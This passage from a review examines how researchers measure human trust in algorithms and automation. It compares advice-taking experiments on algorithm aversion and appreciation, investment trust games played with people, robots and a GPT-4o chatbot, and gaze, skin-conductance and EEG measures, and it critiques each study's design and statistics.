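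Participants who had seen the model's results were much less likely to bet on it, even though its forecasts would have earned them an average of $1.78, compared with $1.38 for their own. They also lost more confidence in the model after seeing its errors than in themselves after seeing their own. Confidence in the model was 3.04 and 3.17 out of 5 in the groups that had not seen its results, but 2.49 and 2.63 in the groups that had. Seeing their own results did not significantly lower participants' confidence in themselves.

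The researchers found the same pattern when 410 people, and then another 1,036, ranked US states by their number of airline passengers. People's errors were nearly twice as large as the model's. Across all five studies, 83% of the participants who saw both sets of forecasts saw the model do better, but even they were less likely to choose it than people who had not seen it perform. This difference could have been due to chance in the smaller airline study, but it was clear in the larger one.

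Dietvorst and colleagues also found a gap between ratings and choices. After seeing the model perform, people were on average about as confident in its forecasts as in the human ones, but most still bet on the human. From the ratings alone, a researcher would have expected no preference. But the bet depended on more than people's opinion of the model. In one study, a more lenient bonus rule made participants more confident in themselves and less likely to choose the model, while their confidence in the model barely changed.

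### Giving algorithmic advice more weight

Logg and colleagues asked whether people take more advice from an algorithm than from other people. In their first experiment, 202 participants estimated the weight of a 164-pound man from a photograph, received advice of 163 pounds and could then revise their estimates. The advice was the average of many people's estimates, so the researchers could truthfully tell some participants that it came from other people and others that it came from an algorithm.

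The average weight of advice was 0.45 when the advice was attributed to an algorithm and 0.30 when it was attributed to people, although both groups saw the same number. The researchers called this preference algorithm appreciation. They found it again when 215 people predicted the chart positions of songs (0.37 against 0.21) and when 286 people predicted whether a stranger would find someone attractive, funny and enjoyable company (0.38 against 0.26). Because everyone within a task received the same advice, its quality could not explain the difference. When 119 other researchers predicted the outcome of the attraction experiment, they expected the opposite result, with people giving more weight to human advice.

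People can give an algorithm's advice more weight than a person's and still give it too little. In a further experiment, Logg and colleagues told some participants that their advice came from one random person, and others that it came from an algorithm that used estimates from 314 people. On average, participants gave the advice a weight of 0.24 when it was attributed to the person and 0.34 when it was attributed to the algorithm. By the researchers' standard, the ideal weights were 0.5 and 1, so participants fell short by 0.26 with the person and by 0.66 with the algorithm.

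The preference was also not universal. Seventy US national security professionals gave little weight to advice from either source when they forecast political and business events. Members of the public who received "algorithmic" advice on the same questions forecast more accurately than the professionals.

### How the measures contributed to the disagreement

Dietvorst and colleagues made participants choose one forecaster and reject the other, while Logg and colleagues mostly let participants combine the advice with their own estimate. Suppose a person gives an algorithm's advice a weight of 0.45 and another person's advice a weight of 0.30, as the average participant did in the photograph task. By Logg and colleagues' method, she appreciates algorithms. But she still gives her own estimate more weight than the algorithm's, so if she had to stake her bonus on one of the two, she might well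 pick her own. She would then seem averse to algorithms by Dietvorst and colleagues' method, although her opinion of them hasn't changed.

Logg and colleagues tested part of this explanation with the airline task from the earlier experiments, but gave participants no information about past performance. When 403 people chose whose estimate would determine their bonus, 88% chose the algorithm's estimate over another participant's, but only 66% chose it over their own. The preference for the algorithm was therefore weaker when the alternative was their own judgment, though most people still chose the algorithm.

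The remaining difference comes largely from whether participants had seen the algorithm perform. Participants in Logg and colleagues' experiments received no feedback on its accuracy. In the experiments by Dietvorst and colleagues, people who had not seen the model perform either preferred it or were indifferent. Seeing its errors made them less likely to choose it, even when the alternative was another participant's forecasts rather than their own. Logg and colleagues therefore consider the two sets of results consistent. They add that later authors often cite *Algorithm Aversion* as evidence of a general dislike of algorithms, when its main finding is about people who have seen an algorithm err.

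Neither set of experiments shows how much weight people give to an algorithm's advice after watching it make mistakes. The color-estimation experiment by Love and colleagues comes closer, because participants saw the bot's errors after every trial and the most common strategy was still to average its estimate with their own. But the experiment had no human advisor for comparison, so it can't show whether people would have forgiven a person's errors more readily.

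Other evidence suggests that the all-or-nothing choice itself put people off. *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2016) reports three more studies in which participants earned money for accurate forecasts. People would use an imperfect algorithm if they could modify its forecasts, even slightly. A participant who won't stake her whole bonus on an algorithm may therefore still be willing to use most of its advice.

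## The case for trust games played for money

A participant who gives a system 7 out of 7 on a trust questionnaire loses nothing if she is wrong, but if she hands $10 to a stranger who is free to keep it, she can lose the $10. Many economists therefore measure trust with money. In their view, a person shows trust when she risks something of value on another party's choice, and an answer given at no risk is weak evidence that she would do so.

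Advice experiments can involve money too. Dietvorst and colleagues, for example, paid people for accurate forecasts. But a statistical model gains nothing from a bad forecast, whereas the other player in a trust game profits by letting the participant down. The participant therefore has to predict what the other player will choose to do.

### The investment game

Berg, Dickhaut and McCabe (1995), in *Trust, reciprocity, and social history*, described an investment game that later researchers adapted in many ways. Suppose the stake is 100 points, which participants can exchange for money at the end. One round could go like this:

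1. The sender receives 100 points. She sends 60 to a recipient she will never meet and keeps 40.
2. The experimenter triples the 60 points, so the recipient gets 180.
3. The recipient may return any amount, including nothing. He returns 80 and keeps 100.
4. The sender ends with 40 + 80 = 120 points, which is 20 more than she started with.

If the recipient had kept everything, she would have ended with 40. In general:

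sender's final points = 100 − x + 3xr = 100 + x(3r − 1)

Here x is the amount she sends, and r is the share of the tripled amount that the recipient returns. She makes a profit only if r is more than one third. In the example, r is 80/180, or 0.44. Researchers usually treat the amount sent as a measure of the sender's trust and the amount or share returned as a measure of the recipient's trustworthiness.

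If both players care only about their own money, and each knows this about the other, the recipient will keep everything. The sender will foresee this and send nothing. Both could have ended up with more, because sending all 100 points would have given them 300 to divide.

In the original experiment, 32 pairs of students played a single round, and each player started with $10. Nobody, including the experimenters, could find out who had made which decision, so players couldn't build a reputation or be punished for their choices. EconPort's *Trust, reciprocity, and social history*, a summary on an economics teaching website, reports that 30 of the 32 senders sent something, five of them sent the full $10, and the average was $5.16. Of the 28 recipients whose partners had sent more than $1, 12 returned a dollar or nothing, and fewer than half returned more than their partner had sent. On average,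 senders lost about 50 cents.

Berg and colleagues tested whether senders had failed to realize that recipients could keep the money. They gave 28 new pairs a report on what the first 32 pairs had done, which showed that many recipients had kept nearly everything. The new senders still sent slightly more than the first group, $5.36 on average, and made an average profit of $1.10. Confusion about the rules is therefore an unlikely explanation for most of the money sent.

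### Survey answers and money sent

Economists had often measured trust with a question from the General Social Survey, run in the United States since 1972. It asks whether "most people can be trusted" or whether "you can't be too careful in dealing with people". *Understanding Trust* (Sapienza, Toldra and Zingales, 2007) counted about 500 papers on the economic effects of trust that used this question. Unlike the questionnaires about AI systems, the question doesn't ask about anyone in particular.

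*Measuring Trust* (Glaeser, Laibson and colleagues, 2000) found the survey question about whether most people can be trusted too vague to interpret. One respondent may take "most people" to mean her neighbors, while another may think of strangers in a big city. Two people may also agree about how honest others are but differ on what trusting them involves.

Glaeser and colleagues gave Harvard undergraduates a long survey to find out what the answers predict. Three to four weeks later, 196 of them played a version of the investment game. Partners met before playing, and some already knew each other well. Senders started with $15, and the experimenters doubled whatever they sent instead of tripling it.

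Students who said that most people can be trusted sent only 22 cents more than those who said you can't be too careful, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The survey contained twelve measures of trusting attitudes, including two long scales from psychology, and ten of them did not predict the amount sent. The two exceptions were about strangers. For example, students who disagreed with the statement "you can't trust strangers anymore" sent $2.21 more than those who agreed. Questions about past behavior also predicted the amount somewhat. Students who often lent money or belongings, or left their door unlocked, tended to send more, with a correlation of 0.22.

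The general questions were better at predicting what students did as recipients. An index of three such questions had a correlation of 0.34 with the amount recipients gave back. Students who said they trusted people were more trustworthy, but not clearly more willing to risk their own money. Glaeser and colleagues suggest that people may judge whether others are honest by starting from how they would behave themselves.

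The experiment was a weak test of the survey question, though. Of the 96 senders, 71% sent the full $15, which left little variation for any question to predict. The 22-cent difference had a margin of error of about $2. *Measuring trust* (Aksoy, Harwell and colleagues, 2018) repeated the experiment and got the same result. This makes a fluke less likely, but because the procedure was the same, it can't show whether the prior meeting or the smaller multiplier affected the outcome.

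In a second task for money, the Harvard students stated how much an "envelope drop" was worth to them. An experimenter would leave an envelope in a public place, addressed to the student and containing $10. A student who expected passersby to return it would give a higher value. If both this task and the trust game measured general trust in other people, students who scored high on one should have scored high on the other, but the correlation was only 0.16. Trust in a fellow student may differ from trust in a passerby, but if so, neither task measures trust in people generally. Someone who rejects the survey question because it fails to predict the game would also have to explain why one behavioral measure predicts the other so poorly.

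Fehr, Fischbacher and colleagues (2003), in *A Nation-Wide Laboratory*, combined a trust game with a survey of German households. According to Sapienza and colleagues, people who gave more trusting survey answers sent more money but did not return more, which was the reverse of the Harvard results.

Sapienza and colleagues tried to explain the conflict by measuring senders' expectations separately from their transfers. They used data from 502 MBA students at the University of Chicago, who could send up to $50 in multiples of $5. Before playing as recipients, the students predicted how much a recipient would return for each possible transfer, and earned $10 for an accurate prediction. Those who said most people can be trusted expected about 14% more back from large transfers. But answers to that survey question had a correlation of only 0.12 with the amount sent, and so explained less than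 2% of its variance. The question therefore seems mainly to measure beliefs about other people, while the transfer also depends on the sender's own preferences.

The students' expectations closely matched how much they returned when they were recipients. This supports the idea that people judge others by their own behavior, an idea Sapienza and colleagues use to reconcile the earlier studies. Harvard students resemble each other, so a student can reasonably guess what her partner will do by asking what she would do. Her answer to the survey then reveals how trustworthy she is. The students also know each other well enough to have similar expectations, so differences in how much they send come mostly from attitudes to risk and from generosity. German households are more varied and know less about each other, so their expectations differ more and have a greater effect on how much they send.

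This explanation fits all three studies, but Sapienza and colleagues proposed it after seeing the results. The studies also differed in their survey questions and in the rules of the game. A direct test would have similar and dissimilar groups answer the same questions and play the same game.

### Risk, generosity and fear of betrayal

The Chicago experiment also shows how far a transfer can depart from the sender's expectations. On average, students expected a transfer of $50 to bring back $60.40. A student who believed this and wanted only to maximize her average earnings would have sent everything. Only 46 of the 502 students did, and the average transfer was $18.82.

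Some students may have held back because they disliked risk. Sapienza and colleagues measured this with 15 choices between a certain payment and an even chance of winning $200 or nothing. They measured generosity with a group task in which a student could pay $50 into a common pot, knowing that she would get only $15 of it back while others gained. An increase of one standard deviation, a typical difference between people, had the following effects on the amount sent:

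- expected return: about 16% more
- risk aversion: 15% less
- generosity: 10% more

A sender's attitude to risk therefore mattered about as much as her opinion of the recipient. If two groups send different amounts, one may simply contain more people willing to gamble. In this experiment, for example, women sent less than men, but the difference disappeared when the researchers controlled for risk aversion.

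Results from outside the laboratory raise the same problem. Karlan (2005), in *Using Experimental Economics to Measure Social Capital and Predict Financial Decisions*, compared borrowers' behavior in a trust game with their finances. Recipients who returned more money in the game were more likely to repay their loans a year later, which supports using returns to measure trustworthiness. But senders who sent more saved less and had more trouble repaying. Karlan therefore questions whether sending money in the game reflects trust or just a propensity to gamble. Survey answers about trust, fairness and helpfulness also predicted real financial decisions, even though the borrowers had no money at stake when they answered.

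Generosity can raise the amount sent even when the sender expects to lose money. Ashraf, Bohnet and Piankov (2006), in *Decomposing Trust and Trustworthiness*, cite a survey of experiments in which senders on average roughly broke even. If senders sent money purely as an investment, they would be taking a risk for almost no profit. Some presumably send it because they like being kind or want the other player to have some of it.

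James Cox (2004) designed a control game to separate generosity from trust. The sender again decides how much to send, and the experimenter again triples it, but the recipient can't return anything. A sender who only wants a profit will send nothing, so any transfer reflects generosity or a similar motive. Suppose participants send an average of 50 points in the ordinary game and 30 in the control. The expectation of getting something back then accounts for only 20 of the 50 points, whereas an experimenter without the control would have attributed all 50 to trust.

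Iris Bohnet and Richard Zeckhauser (2004) used a different control to study the fear of betrayal. A participant chooses between a certain payment and a gamble that could leave her better or worse off. In one version, another person decides the outcome, and he earns more if she loses. In the other, chance decides, with the same possible payments for both of them. She states the lowest probability of a good outcome at which she would take the gamble. Suppose she would accept 40% from a random draw but demands 55% from a person. Her attitude to risk and her concern for the other player's earnings apply in both versions, so the extra 15 percentage points reflect how much she minds being let down by someone who had a choice. Participants did demand a higher probability when a person decided.

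A participant who hates betrayal may therefore send little money even if she thinks most recipients are honest. She could have high trust by Lee and See's definition, because she expects the other player to help her, but the game would record low trust.

These controls take extra time or participants. If different people play the ordinary game and Cox's control, the difference between the two average transfers is the average amount sent out of trust, but it doesn't give a trust score for each person. To compare the part of each person's transfer due to trust with their questionnaire answers, researchers need the same person to play both versions, and playing the first may influence how they play the second.

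### Robots and chatbots as recipients

Researchers who study robots have turned to trust games because they are dissatisfied with questionnaires. In *Trust in Humans and Robots*, Schniter, Shields and Sznycer (2018) cite an earlier review, which found that almost everything known about trust in robots came from people's own reports. They worry that people may say they trust a robot but act as if they don't.

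Their experiment with 387 participants, mostly undergraduates, had three conditions. Senders started with $10, and the experimenters tripled the amount sent. The "robot" was a computer program that picked each return at random from those real people had made after receiving the same amount, and senders knew this.

| Recipient | Who decides the return | Who keeps the rest | Average sent |
|---|---|---|---|
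| Human | The human recipient | The human recipient | $6.01 |
| Robot alone | The program | Nobody | $6.11 |
| Robot with a human beneficiary | The program | A person who makes no decisions | $6.18 |

The averages are nearly identical. But given the number of participants and the spread of their transfers, the results are still compatible with a real difference of about a dollar between the human and the robot alone, and the study could easily have missed a smaller difference in trust.

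Equal transfers also don't show that senders had the same motives. Nobody benefits from generosity to the robot alone, so senders should send it less if part of what they send to humans is a gift. But the robot can't betray them, so people who fear betrayal might send it more, and the two effects could cancel out. Schniter and colleagues had predicted equal transfers because senders in all three conditions could earn money and learn how trustworthy other people are.

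The robot chose its returns by copying human decisions, so senders in every condition were betting on how generous people had been. This makes the match less surprising. A robot with its own decision rule would have been a harder test, because senders would have had to form an opinion of the machine.

Participants' emotion ratings after the game did differ between conditions. Senders who got more back felt more grateful in all three conditions, but the correlation was 0.70 with a human, 0.42 with the robot alone and 0.28 with the robot that had a beneficiary. Senders who had sent little felt guiltier if a human stood to gain from their transfer, but with the robot alone, guilt was unrelated to the amount sent. In this experiment, a free questionnaire showed differences that the transfers did not. Emotions such as gratitude and anger could affect whether people trust the same partner again,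 which a single round can't show.

Wu and colleagues (2016) did find a difference over time. Players in their game entrusted coins to a partner they believed was either a human or a robot. They cooperated with both at similar rates but grew to trust the robot more completely. Findings from other kinds of experiment are also mixed. *We and It* (Chugunova and Sele, 2020) reviewed more than 110 experiments on how people interact with machines and described the findings as seemingly inconsistent.

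A much larger study, *Humanlike AI Design Increases Anthropomorphism but Yields Divergent Outcomes on Engagement* (Schimmelpfennig, Diaz and colleagues, 2025), used both a trust game and questionnaire items. The 2,400 participants came from Brazil, Egypt, Germany, India, Japan and the United States, with 400 from each country. They chatted for at least four minutes about everyday topics such as food with a chatbot based on OpenAI's GPT-4o.

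The researchers made four versions of the chatbot by varying its presentation and its social behavior. The more humanlike presentation had a personal name, a human emoji, informal language and replies that varied in speed and length, while the machine-like one had a robot emoji and a neutral, consistent style. In its social behavior, the chatbot either showed warmth and empathy and asked friendly follow-up questions, or kept to the facts.

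After the conversation, participants rated how much they trusted the system, whether they trusted its information to be correct, and whether they would trust it more than other humans. They also had 100 points, worth real money, and could send any number of them to the chatbot. The experimenters tripled the points sent, and the chatbot decided how many to return.

Participants rated the most humanlike version of the chatbot 0.39 points higher than the least humanlike one on a five-point scale from machine-like to humanlike, and they sent it more messages. But across all six countries, neither self-reported trust nor the number of points sent rose significantly. The researchers could rule out any difference in points sent larger than a fifth of a standard deviation. Ratings of the chatbot's competence and intelligence also stayed about the same. Schimmelpfennig and colleagues suggest that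 trust did not increase because a friendlier manner hadn't convinced people that the chatbot was more able to help them.

Neither measure changed much. This agreement is weak evidence that they measure the same thing, because two unrelated measures would also agree if the chatbot's design affected neither. A better test would be whether participants who reported more trust also sent more points, but the paper doesn't report that correlation.

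Results within countries were less uniform. In Brazil, more humanlike design raised self-reported trust. In Japan, the version with humanlike presentation but no added warmth lowered it. The case that both measures capture the same attitude would be stronger if users had also clearly sent more points in Brazil and fewer in Japan. But each version had only about 100 users per country, so the study could detect only fairly large effects. The researchers treat these comparisons as exploratory, and an upload error kept them from formally registering their analysis plan before collecting the data.

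### What a machine could want with the money

In a game between people, the sender knows that the recipient might keep the money because he can spend it. A program has no obvious use for money. When nobody receives what the robot keeps, as in one of the conditions designed by Schniter and colleagues, the sender still risks her own money, but the risk resembles that of a lottery ticket because there is no selfish recipient to worry about.

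Schimmelpfennig and colleagues told participants that their chatbot's decision process was unknown and that it was motivated to maximize its own points. In a single round, a recipient that did this perfectly would return nothing. A participant who fully believed the instruction and wanted to earn as much as possible should therefore have sent nothing, however much she trusted the chatbot's information. A low transfer could thus show that a participant trusted the experimenters' description of the game. Those who sent points may have doubted the instruction, expected the chatbot to behave like a fair-minded person, or enjoyed the gamble.

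Experimenters could instead let a person or a company keep what the machine doesn't return, but then the sender may be reacting to that beneficiary. She might send more because a fellow student benefits, or less because she resents giving money to a technology company. Cox's control, in which the machine can't return anything, would help detect this. If senders give just as much in the control, the transfer reflects their attitude to the beneficiary and not their trust in the machine.

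Even a well-designed game may have little to do with accepting factual advice. Suppose a patient asks a chatbot whether she can safely take two medicines together. Her main worry is that it might get the answer wrong, and she would learn almost nothing about that from whether it shares 180 points fairly. In the terms that Mayer, Davis and Schoorman used for trust in organizations, the game is mostly about benevolence and integrity, while factual advice depends largely on ability. She could reasonably send the chatbot no points and still follow its advice.

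The patient can also compare the chatbot's answer with what she already knows, and may ignore it because she is confident in her own judgment. A sender has no answer of her own to compare. She knows what she will have if she sends nothing, but she must commit any points she sends before seeing what the recipient does. Her decision is closer to delegating a task without seeing the output, as some participants had to do in the experiment by Zhang and colleagues, than to revising an answer after advice.

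The game is more relevant when an AI system controls a user's resources and someone else could profit from their misuse. Suppose a shopping assistant can spend up to $500 of a customer's money and earns a commission on some products. How much she lets it spend depends on whether she expects it to put her interests first, much as a sender's decision does in the game. An experimenter could give participants a real budget to hand over, and they would understand a commission as a motive much more easily than a chatbot's desire for points.

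For factual advice, researchers can put money at stake without a trust game, either with a bonus for accuracy or with donations, as Maier and colleagues did in a 2026 experiment. With a bonus, participants lose money if they follow wrong advice, and wrong advice is also the main risk when people ask a chatbot for facts.

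## The case for gaze, bodily and brain signals

Questionnaires, advice experiments and trust games record trust at a few moments. Suppose a self-driving car brakes late at a junction. The passenger tenses and watches the road for several seconds, then relaxes and goes back to her phone. If she never touches the controls, a record of her behavior shows constant reliance, and she may have forgotten the incident by the time a researcher asks her to rate the car at the end of the trip. But sensors could have recorded how her eyes, skin and brain responded when it happened.

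Researchers who favor such signals object that questionnaires interrupt the task. Stites, Matzen and colleagues (2026), in *Psychophysiological markers of trust in automation*, add that asking people for a rating makes them more aware of their own trust. According to de Visser, Beatty and colleagues (2018), in *Learning From the Slips of Others*, thinking about how much you trust something can change your opinion of it. If so, asking for a rating every minute may cause some of the changes a researcher records.

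Records of decisions avoid this problem, but people can make the same decision with very different levels of trust. A continuous signal might show those differences in trust.

Some researchers also want to build machines that respond to changes in their users' trust, including Akash, Hu and colleagues in *A Classification Model for Sensing Human Trust in Machines Using EEG* (2018). For example, a car might explain its decisions in more detail when the driver's trust falls. It would need a constantly updated estimate of her trust, and she can't keep filling in a questionnaire while she drives.

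### Looking less at a trusted system

The argument for gaze is that people check a system less when they trust it. An eye tracker records where a person looks many times a second. The researcher marks the area that shows the automation's work, such as one panel of a control screen, and measures how often and how long the person looks there. In a self-driving car, the relevant area is usually the road, because a driver who watches the road is checking on the car.

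Sebastian Hergeth and colleagues tested this idea in *Keep Your Scanners Peeled* (2016). Thirty-five people worked on a visually demanding side task in a driving simulator while the car drove itself. Those who reported more trust monitored the driving less often. The correlation was −0.25 for their general tendency to trust automation and −0.27 for their trust in the situation. Monitoring also became less frequent as trust rose over the session.

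These correlations are weak. A correlation of −0.27 accounts for about 7% of the variance, and with 35 people the true value could plausibly be from about −0.55 to slightly above zero.

Patton (2023), in *The Influence of Trust, Self-Confidence and Task Difficulty on Automation Use*, averaged the correlations between trust and monitoring from what she counts as four earlier studies and got −0.14. One of them measured clicks instead of gaze. Participants could click to reveal more information before they accepted or rejected the automation's suggestion, and those who reported more trust clicked more (r = 0.35). Patton argues that this is a different kind of checking, because opening and understanding new information takes much more effort than a glance. Without the click study, the average is −0.31, about twice the size of the 0.15 correlation she found between trust and reliance.

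The −0.31 figure is based on very little data. It is the average of three correlations, two of which come from the same 35 drivers in Hergeth and colleagues' experiment. The third, −0.41, comes from a 1996 experiment with six people. Patton gave all three equal weight. Weighting them by number of participants gives −0.27, which almost entirely reflects Hergeth's drivers.

*A Meta-Analytic Approach to Investigating the Relationship Between Human-Automation Trust and Attention* (Sato, Inman and colleagues, 2023) combined three experiments and used Lee and See's three categories to separate trust in the automation's performance, its workings and its designers' purpose. People who trusted its performance more looked less often at the task it was handling, but the analysis found no such relationship for the other two kinds of trust. This makes sense, because a glance at a panel can reveal an error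 but not a designer's motives.

People also look at automation less when they are busy. Patton describes an experiment by Zhang and Yang in which a heavier task load reduced the time participants spent looking at the automated task but did not change their trust. A researcher relying on gaze alone would have concluded that trust had risen. In an experiment by Karpinsky and colleagues, participants with a heavier workload looked at the automated task less and also trusted the automation less, so the same researcher would have inferred a rise in trust when it had fallen.

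Gaze is also hard to separate from behavior. Patton notes that researchers use glances at automation to measure dependence as well as trust, so a correlation between gaze and trust ratings may be just another correlation between behavior and attitude.

### Skin conductance and heart rate

Skin conductance rises when the sweat glands become more active, and electrodes on the fingers can detect this within seconds. Heart-rate variability, the variation in the time between heartbeats, tends to be high in relaxed people and low in people under stress. The argument for both measures is that working with a trusted partner is less stressful, so trust should lower skin conductance and raise heart-rate variability.

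However, both signals reflect arousal, which has many causes. Kohn and colleagues list anxiety, hard mental work and pleasant excitement among the causes of higher skin conductance, and they cite research in which it rose as people became more engaged with a robot. If a museum visitor's skin conductance rises when she meets a robot guide, she may distrust the robot, enjoy its company, or be struggling to follow what it says about the exhibits.

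Heart measures have a mixed record. Kohn and colleagues cite one successful use of heart rate in a self-driving car, based on the assumption that people who trust the car stay calmer during an accident, but heart rate was only one part of a combined measure. Stites and colleagues describe an experiment with a self-driving golf cart in which Nathan Tenhundfeld and others recorded people's trust ratings, behavior, heart rate and heart-rate variability. The measures agreed little with one another. One possible reason is that the heart measures covered the 20 seconds after each incident, which is too long to follow a brief loss of trust.

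### Brain responses to a machine's errors

Electroencephalography (EEG) records the brain's electrical activity through electrodes on the scalp. An event-related potential is the EEG response to a particular kind of event, such as a wrong answer on a screen, usually averaged over many trials. Functional near-infrared spectroscopy (fNIRS) shines light into the head to measure blood oxygen, which indicates how active a brain region is.

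When people make a mistake in a fast task, their EEG shows a negative wave within about a tenth of a second, followed by a positive one. Many researchers think the negative wave reflects automatic detection of the error and that the positive wave, called the error positivity, reflects awareness of it. Similar waves appear when people watch someone else make a mistake. De Visser and colleagues examined whether they also appear when people watch a machine err, and whether their size depends on trust in the machine.

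The analysis covered 19 of the 21 people recruited. They watched four algorithms perform a simple task: an arrow appeared on the screen, and the algorithm lit a circle on the left or right to show which way it pointed. Two algorithms were right 90% of the time and the other two 60%. As a cover story, participants were told that top programmers had written one algorithm at each accuracy level and poor programmers had written the other. After each block of 160 trials, participants rated their trust in the algorithm from 0 to 9.

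The error positivity averaged 6.3 microvolts after errors by the more accurate algorithms and 3.6 after errors by the less accurate ones. It was also larger when participants reported more trust, by 0.18 standard deviations for each standard deviation in the ratings. The cover story had no detectable effect on the brain responses and affected the ratings only at the start.

De Visser and colleagues concluded that awareness of errors is a critical part of how people come to trust an algorithm. A simpler explanation is that the more accurate algorithms made fewer errors, and rare events tend to produce larger brain responses. The more accurate algorithms also earned higher ratings. The statistical model relating brain responses to ratings did not adjust for accuracy, so the two could be related only because both depended on accuracy.

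Stites and colleagues repeated the experiment with some changes. They showed 24 employees of Sandia National Laboratories, a US research center, the letter S or H, followed by a simulated machine learning model's answer. The model was right 60% or 90% of the time. In half of the blocks, it was also biased, meaning it was more accurate for one letter than the other. Participants rated their trust from 1 to 5 after each block. They rated the more accurate model higher, but their brain responses differed from those in the earlier experiment.

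| Brain response | De Visser and colleagues | Stites and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Early negative wave | Stronger after errors, but unrelated to accuracy or trust ratings | No difference between errors and correct answers |
| Error positivity | Larger after errors by accurate algorithms, and larger with higher trust ratings | Larger after errors, but unrelated to the model's accuracy or trust ratings |
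| Later positive wave | Not reported | Larger after errors by the accurate model, and smaller with higher trust ratings in one of four blocks |

Stites and colleagues calculated 12 correlations between brain responses and trust ratings, one for each of the three waves in each of the four blocks. Only one was significant, at −0.486, for the later positive wave when the model was biased and 60% accurate. They corrected for the four tests on each wave but not for all 12 together. This result would not have been significant if they had corrected for all 12.

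The direction of the relationship is also inconsistent. In the earlier experiment, people with larger responses to errors reported more trust, perhaps because errors surprise people who expect good performance. In the later one, people with larger responses reported less trust in the block with the significant correlation, perhaps because they noticed the errors more and lowered their opinion of the model. Both explanations are plausible, but a researcher with only the brain signal would not know which to apply. The review *Neural Correlates of Trust in Automation* describes de Visser and colleagues' result as a negative relationship between brain activation and trust, but their paper reports a positive one for the error positivity.

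Participants in both experiments watched without acting on the answers, and the errors had no consequences for them. Lee and See's definition of trust requires vulnerability, so even a perfect match between brain responses and ratings would show little about trust as they define it.

Event-related potentials also don't provide the promised moment-to-moment measure of trust. A single response is hard to distinguish from the rest of the brain's activity, so researchers average many of them. De Visser and colleagues averaged responses to about 43 errors per person for each of the more accurate algorithms. The average shows how a participant responded to errors over the whole experiment, but not whether she lost trust after the tenth error.

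### Training software to recognize trust

Akash and colleagues tried to estimate trust continuously. They had 48 people use a simulated car with a sensor that reported either an obstacle or a clear road. After each report, participants pressed "trust" or "distrust" and learned whether they had been correct. The sensor was always right in reliable trials and right half the time in faulty trials. The researchers recorded EEG and skin conductance and analyzed data from 45 participants.

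They divided the time between each report and the participant's response into one-second segments, about 129 per person. From each segment, they calculated 149 features, such as the strength of brain waves in a given frequency range. They then trained a classifier, a program that sorts data into categories, to label each segment as trust or distrust.

Akash and colleagues used a separate classifier for each participant. When all the classifiers used the same 12 features, they were right about 71% of the time on average, compared with about 50% for random guessing. When the researchers chose features separately for each person, the average rose to 79%, with a range from 62% to 100%.

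Akash and colleagues labeled every segment from a reliable trial as trust and every segment from a faulty trial as distrust, even if the participant had pressed the opposite button. They justified this with data from 581 people who did the task online, whose average responses followed the sensor's accuracy. But an average does not show what any one person thought. Akash and colleagues suggest that one participant with poor results may never have decided whether to trust the sensor, even when it was reliable. If so, that participant's labels were wrong, and the classifier's "errors" may have been correct.

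The testing method probably made the classifiers look more accurate than they would be in use. Neighboring segments of each person's data overlapped by half, so splitting the segments at random into training and test sets put some of the same data in both. Each person also saw the reliable trials in one block and the faulty ones in another, so anything that changed over time, such as tiredness or the contact between the electrodes and the skin, could have helped a classifier tell the blocks apart. Half of the participants saw the blocks in the opposite order, but this does not remove the problem because each classifier was trained on only one person's data.

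A harder test would be to train a classifier on the first 40 trials and apply it to the remaining 60, in which the sensor alternated between reliable and faulty. Akash and colleagues left those 60 trials out of this analysis and used them for separate work on how trust changes.

Classifiers trained on one person may also be of little use for another. *Monitoring Trust in Human-Machine Interactions for Public Sector Applications* (2020) raises this problem with an earlier study that used a similar method, noting that the important EEG features vary substantially between people. In the experiment by Akash and colleagues, a feature could be listed among the most common if it mattered for as few as four of the 45 participants. A car with this technology would probably have to learn each new driver's signals before it could estimate that driver's trust.

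### Inferring trust from a signal

Even if distrust reliably produces a signal, the signal may not be good evidence of distrust. Suppose a driver distrusts her car in 100 of 1,000 short periods, and her skin conductance jumps in 80 of those 100. Traffic, mental effort and surprise also make it jump in 270 of the other 900 periods. A system that treated every jump as a sign of distrust would be right about only 80 of the 350 jumps, or 23%.

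The same problem applies to brain responses. Stites and colleagues acknowledge that no event-related potential is specific to trust in automation. They interpret the later positive wave as a response to surprising events, and an unexpected error can surprise someone without changing their opinion of the system. For example, a driver who knows that her navigation app gets about one street in fifty wrong could be startled by each error and still trust the app as much as before.

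Training a classifier does not solve the problem, because someone has to label which examples count as trust. If the labels come from questionnaires, the classifier learns to predict questionnaire answers, including any given out of politeness. If they come from decisions to accept advice, it may learn to recognize when people are busy. If they come from the type of trial, as in the experiment by Akash and colleagues, it could reach 100% accuracy by detecting the frustration of working with a faulty sensor.

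The main evidence that gaze reflects trust is that it correlates with questionnaire ratings of trust, which weakens the case against questionnaires. Researchers who think people can't report their own trust accurately can't use those correlations to show that gaze is a better measure. They can still make the more modest but useful claim that gaze provides similar information more often and without interrupting anyone.

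### Combining signals and following one person

Defenders of these measures can reply that several ambiguous signals may be less ambiguous together. Suppose distrust and a difficult side task both raise a driver's skin conductance, but distrust makes her look at the road more and the side task makes her look at it less. Skin conductance alone can't separate the two, but combining it with gaze can. *Gaze behaviour and electrodermal activity* reports results of this kind from automated driving, where people who reported more trust looked at the road less, paid more attention to a side task and had lower skin conductance.

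Adding signals does not remove every alternative explanation, though. If a deer runs into the road, the driver will look up and her skin conductance will rise, whatever she thinks of the car. Researchers can deal with some of these cases by recording what happened on the road and comparing how she responds to the car's errors with how she responds to equally sudden events the car did not cause.

It also helps to compare people with themselves, because some people sweat more or look around more than others for reasons unrelated to trust. If a driver usually checks the road 10 times a minute and starts checking it 20 times a minute after the car brakes late, her usual rate is a better baseline than another driver's. But practice could still reduce both her checking and her reported distrust over an hour. A good experiment would therefore make the automation less reliable partway through while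 keeping the workload the same, then make it reliable again. A signal that followed trust should change when reliability drops and change back when it recovers.

These designs still need some measure of what people think. Walker and colleagues suggest that researchers consider combining questionnaires with eye tracking, and call for better measures of short-term changes in trust. For example, researchers could ask for trust ratings at a few planned moments and use gaze to estimate how trust changed in between.

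### When the equipment is worth its cost

Of these measures, eye tracking has the strongest case. Kohn and colleagues recommend it for tasks in which people can watch the automation at work, such as automated driving or factory control. In these tasks, stopping people to ask questions can be dangerous or unrealistic, people may go a long time without making a decision that researchers could record, and the automation's work appears in a distinct part of their view. Modern eye trackers also no longer need a chin rest or heavy headgear.

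Kohn and colleagues advise against using skin conductance or heart-rate variability as the main measure of trust until researchers have validated them further. They recommend brain measures mainly for research on how trust works rather than for routine experiments. Collecting these signals can also be laborious. Stites and colleagues ran sessions of up to three hours and had to discard an average of 21.5% of trials because of blinks, movement and other noise.

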